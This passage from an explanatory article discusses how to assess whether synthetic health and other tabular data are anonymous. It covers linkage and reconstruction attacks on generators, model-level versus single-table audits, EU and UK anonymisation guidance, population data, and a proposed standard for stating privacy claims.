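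1. They ran Avatar 200 times on the real data and recorded which synthetic rows came from each person.
2. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each person's synthetic rows.
3. They assigned each published row to the person whose distribution made it most likely.

| Dataset | Random guess | Nearest real record | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (449 records) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |
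| AIDS trial (2,139 records) | 0.05% | 4% | 29% |
| Californian housing (20,640 records) | 0.005% | 6% | 21% |

Knowing the method doesn't always help. When SMOTE generated the housing data, choosing the nearest real record linked 50% of the rows correctly, while the tailored attack linked 35%. The tailored attack in the table also requires the entire original dataset, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic for an outsider.

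The reconstruction attack needs only the synthetic table and knowledge of the method. With k = 2, every Avatar row lies between two real records. The attacker draws lines through synthetic rows that are close together or aligned, and looks for points where many lines cross, since these are probably real records. This recovered 122 of the 449 breast cancer records, and 80% of its reconstructions were correct after filtering. On the other datasets, at most 6% were correct after the same filtering. However, two public releases of data on multiple sclerosis patients used k = 2, and the studies that described them reported this setting.

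A test that ignores the generator can reveal a leak, but finding no leak supports only a claim of anonymity against attackers who don't know the method. The hospital can't assume that attackers won't know it, because scientific publications usually name the software. The hospital should at least ask its vendor which method the product uses and whether anyone has published an attack on it.

Knowing the method can also expose a false guarantee. Simulant's creators say that its noise provides differential privacy, but *Neighborhood Watch* points out that the program multiplies values by random noise, so zeros stay zero, and chooses seeds and neighbours without any protection.

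### One table or the model behind it

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that an assessor should judge the trained model instead of a single table. The model has processed the real records, nobody knows in advance how much it has memorised, and each table is only one sample of what it can produce.

Suppose that each time the hospital's generator draws a row, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it produces the full record of the man with four heart attacks, and that it would almost never do so if he had not been in the training set. The chance that a table of 9,000 rows contains his record is

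1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 9%. A customer who draws a million rows is almost certain to get it. An audit of one table would probably miss this leak, and the hospital might then wrongly conclude that it could safely sell access to the generator.

Ganev and De Cristofaro note that European regulators took a similar view of AI models in a 2024 opinion, where they asked assessors to consider direct access to the model. The researchers prefer differential privacy partly because its guarantee covers the model, so the owner can generate any number of tables without weakening the guarantee. They conclude that models trained without differential privacy, and the data those models produce, should not count as sufficiently anonymised.

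That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only two of the eight attacks they list work without access to the generator or its software. A successful attack also shows only that a particular generator can leak, not that every table from every unprotected generator leaks.

The main reply is that many owners publish one dataset and nothing else. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues point out that the owner controls access to the generator, and that outsiders usually lack the access that stronger attacks require. Whether this reply is right depends on the release.

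| Release | What the assessor should test |
|---|---|
| One file, with the generator deleted or locked away | That file |
| A new file every year | All the files together |
| A query service | The trained model, with as many rows as customers can draw |
| The model itself | The model, including its parameters |

Ganev and De Cristofaro are right about the last three. For a single file, the reply is right that the attacker can't query the trained model, but he may be able to run the same software on similar records, so the assessor should include shadow models if the software is available. A test of the model can't replace a test of the file. In the example above, 91% of the possible tables don't contain the man's record, and the hospital needs to know whether its table is one of the other 9%.

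### The legal tests

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. Training a generator on patients' records uses personal data, so the GDPR applies to that step even if the resulting table is anonymous.

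The most recent European guidance is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. It updates the 2014 opinion that named singling out, linkability and inference as the three risks. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026.

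The draft turns the three risks into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. If a dataset meets all three, its owner can safely treat it as anonymous. If it fails one, the owner has to investigate further, and the data may still turn out to be anonymous. The researchers who measure these risks disagree about which attack corresponds to which risk.

| Legal risk | Measures that address it | What they can miss |
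|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Anonymeter's guesses about unique people; searches for rare details; comparing outputs with and without a person | Unique combinations that nobody searched for |
| Linkability | Anonymeter's linkability attack; membership inference; matching synthetic rows to their seeds | Links to outside databases that the assessor doesn't have |
| Inference | Attribute inference, corrected with a control group | Harmful conclusions that are true of people outside the data too |

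Ganev and De Cristofaro use membership inference to test linkability, whereas Plasencia Palacios and colleagues place it under singling out, so the same successful attack could count against a table as evidence of either risk. A vendor who claims that its product "passes linkability" should say which attack it used, especially since Ganev and De Cristofaro cite evidence that Anonymeter's linkability attack barely detects leaks even from generators that are clearly not private.

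No regulator has set an AUC below which data are anonymous. The EDPB asks whether an identification technique gives an answer precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is closer to this question than the AUC is. The draft also defines a "record" as all the values known to relate to one individual. A test of single visits would therefore use the wrong unit for the man with 25 hospital visits.

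Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. This approach draws on the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), which concerned data about a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. An EU agency had passed the data to another organisation in pseudonymised form, meaning without direct identifiers. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case then returned to a lower court, and both parties withdrew it before a final judgment, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*.

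For the hospital, this means that the right attacker depends on the recipient:

- If it gives the table to an independent research institute, the assessor should consider what the institute could do. The EDPB uses a similar example.
- If it publishes the table online, the assessor has to consider skilled strangers. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court took into account the skills of investigative journalists.
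- If a contractor analyses the table on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's own position counts. The hospital has the original records, so it could carry out the linkage attack on Avatar that would be unrealistic for an outsider.

The draft also offers a simplified approach, which ignores differences between possible attackers. An owner who uses it may treat some anonymous data as personal, but can be more confident that data which pass are anonymous.

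European regulators encourage the use of synthetic data without declaring it anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend that developers consider synthetic data as a way to collect less personal data. They list anonymisation as a separate option.

Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the UK Information Commissioner's Office requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently remote". It asks owners to imagine a motivated intruder, a competent person with appropriate resources who wants to identify people. It also suggests using differential privacy to protect outliers in synthetic data. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said that distance scores alone don't address all privacy concerns and that membership inference attacks can help.

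### When everyone is in the data

Suppose a health ministry, rather than a single hospital, wants to publish a synthetic version of its records on every resident. Snoke (2026) argues in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that the standard tests don't apply in this case.

Membership inference is pointless if everyone already knows that all residents are in the data. An attacker may still want to know whether a woman belongs to a sensitive group within the population, such as those who have had an abortion, but that is attribute inference. Its results can't be compared with the usual control group, because nobody is outside the data.

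Singling out becomes easier when the data cover the whole population. Suppose three men in the country share the same age, postcode and number of heart attacks. If the data are a 10% sample that includes one of them, there is an 81% chance (0.9²) that neither of the others is in it. He then looks unique, but an attacker can't be sure that he is. With data on the whole population, a man who looks unique is unique, and an accurate synthetic table may reveal this. Snoke considers the lack of good measures for this risk a weakness of current methods.

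The ministry could train the generator on a random sample and hold back everyone else's records, which would make the usual tests possible. Snoke accepts this only if the resulting table still serves its purpose. Anyone who wants to replace the full population data would have to show that a generator trained on a sample is good enough.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe another kind of control, which needs no outsiders. The assessor replaces one person's sensitive value with a random one before training. No general pattern can predict a random value, so if attackers guess such values better than chance, the generator must have leaked something about those records. They used 100 of these altered records per dataset. For GTCAP, an inference measure that looks for similar synthetic rows with the same sensitive value, nearly all of the apparent success came from general patterns. The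 ministry could run the same test, but it would have to retrain the generator on the altered data.

Even this doesn't settle which inferences are acceptable. If the table shows that every miner in a small village has a lung disease, it could harm all of them, even though removing any one miner from the data would change nothing. Snoke concludes that this requires a policy decision, perhaps based on the size of the group, the possible harm or how vulnerable the people are. He offers these criteria as ideas, not recommendations.

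### What a publisher should state

Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim that synthetic data is private needs evidence, like any other scientific claim. They used a program to screen papers from three leading AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. Many of the papers that used synthetic data mentioned privacy, but at the one conference they examined most closely, only a small minority of those papers gave a formal guarantee or tested privacy with an attack. The program searched for certain kinds of language, so it could count papers that mentioned privacy without claiming to protect it. At one conference, nearly every paper mentioned privacy because the organisers required an ethics statement. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers rarely test privacy than that they often make false claims about it.

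They propose a "Minimum Privacy Claim Standard". Publishers should say whether they use synthetic data merely as a precaution or as evidence of privacy. A precaution needs no further justification. Anyone who claims privacy should state three things:

- **Threat model:** who the attacker is and what the data should prevent them from learning.
- **Scope:** which risks the claim covers and which it doesn't.
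- **Evidence:** at least one suitable result, such as a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an attack-based audit or separate results for different groups.

Zhao and colleagues also respond to people who think this is unnecessary. Some say that synthetic data is a practical way to reduce exposure and that audits may be impractical. The researchers agree that synthetic data can reduce exposure, but object to treating it as proof of privacy. Others say that finding no leak is the best evidence anyone can expect. The researchers reply that such a result is useful but shouldn't be treated as conclusive. A third group would require disclosure without testing, which Zhao and colleagues consider helpful but incomplete, because a description can't show how much the risk has fallen.

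Vendors' certificates don't show that synthetic data are anonymous. Zhao and colleagues note that two common ones, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, cover how securely a company handles data and do not test what its synthetic data reveal. A favourable legal classification doesn't show anonymity either. Zhao and colleagues describe recent American legislation, including a law in Utah, that treats synthetic data as non-personal if they contain no direct identifiers.

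The standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy, because a publisher could satisfy it with one weak attack or a guarantee with a very large ε. The planted leaks show that a publisher who ran only DOMIAS on the Texas data could have released every training record and reported almost no risk. The evidence should therefore include the smallest leak the test could have detected.

For the hospital, a statement that meets the standard might read: "We published one table of 9,000 rows and deleted the generator. We tested whether someone who knows our software, has 1,500 similar records and knows a patient's full history could tell that the patient was in the training set. The attack found 1.2% of members and wrongly flagged 1% of 1,500 non-members. In a trial, it detected 50 copied records. We did not test what the table reveals about doctors." Another researcher could challenge this statement by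 running a stronger attack or showing that outsiders know more than the hospital assumed.
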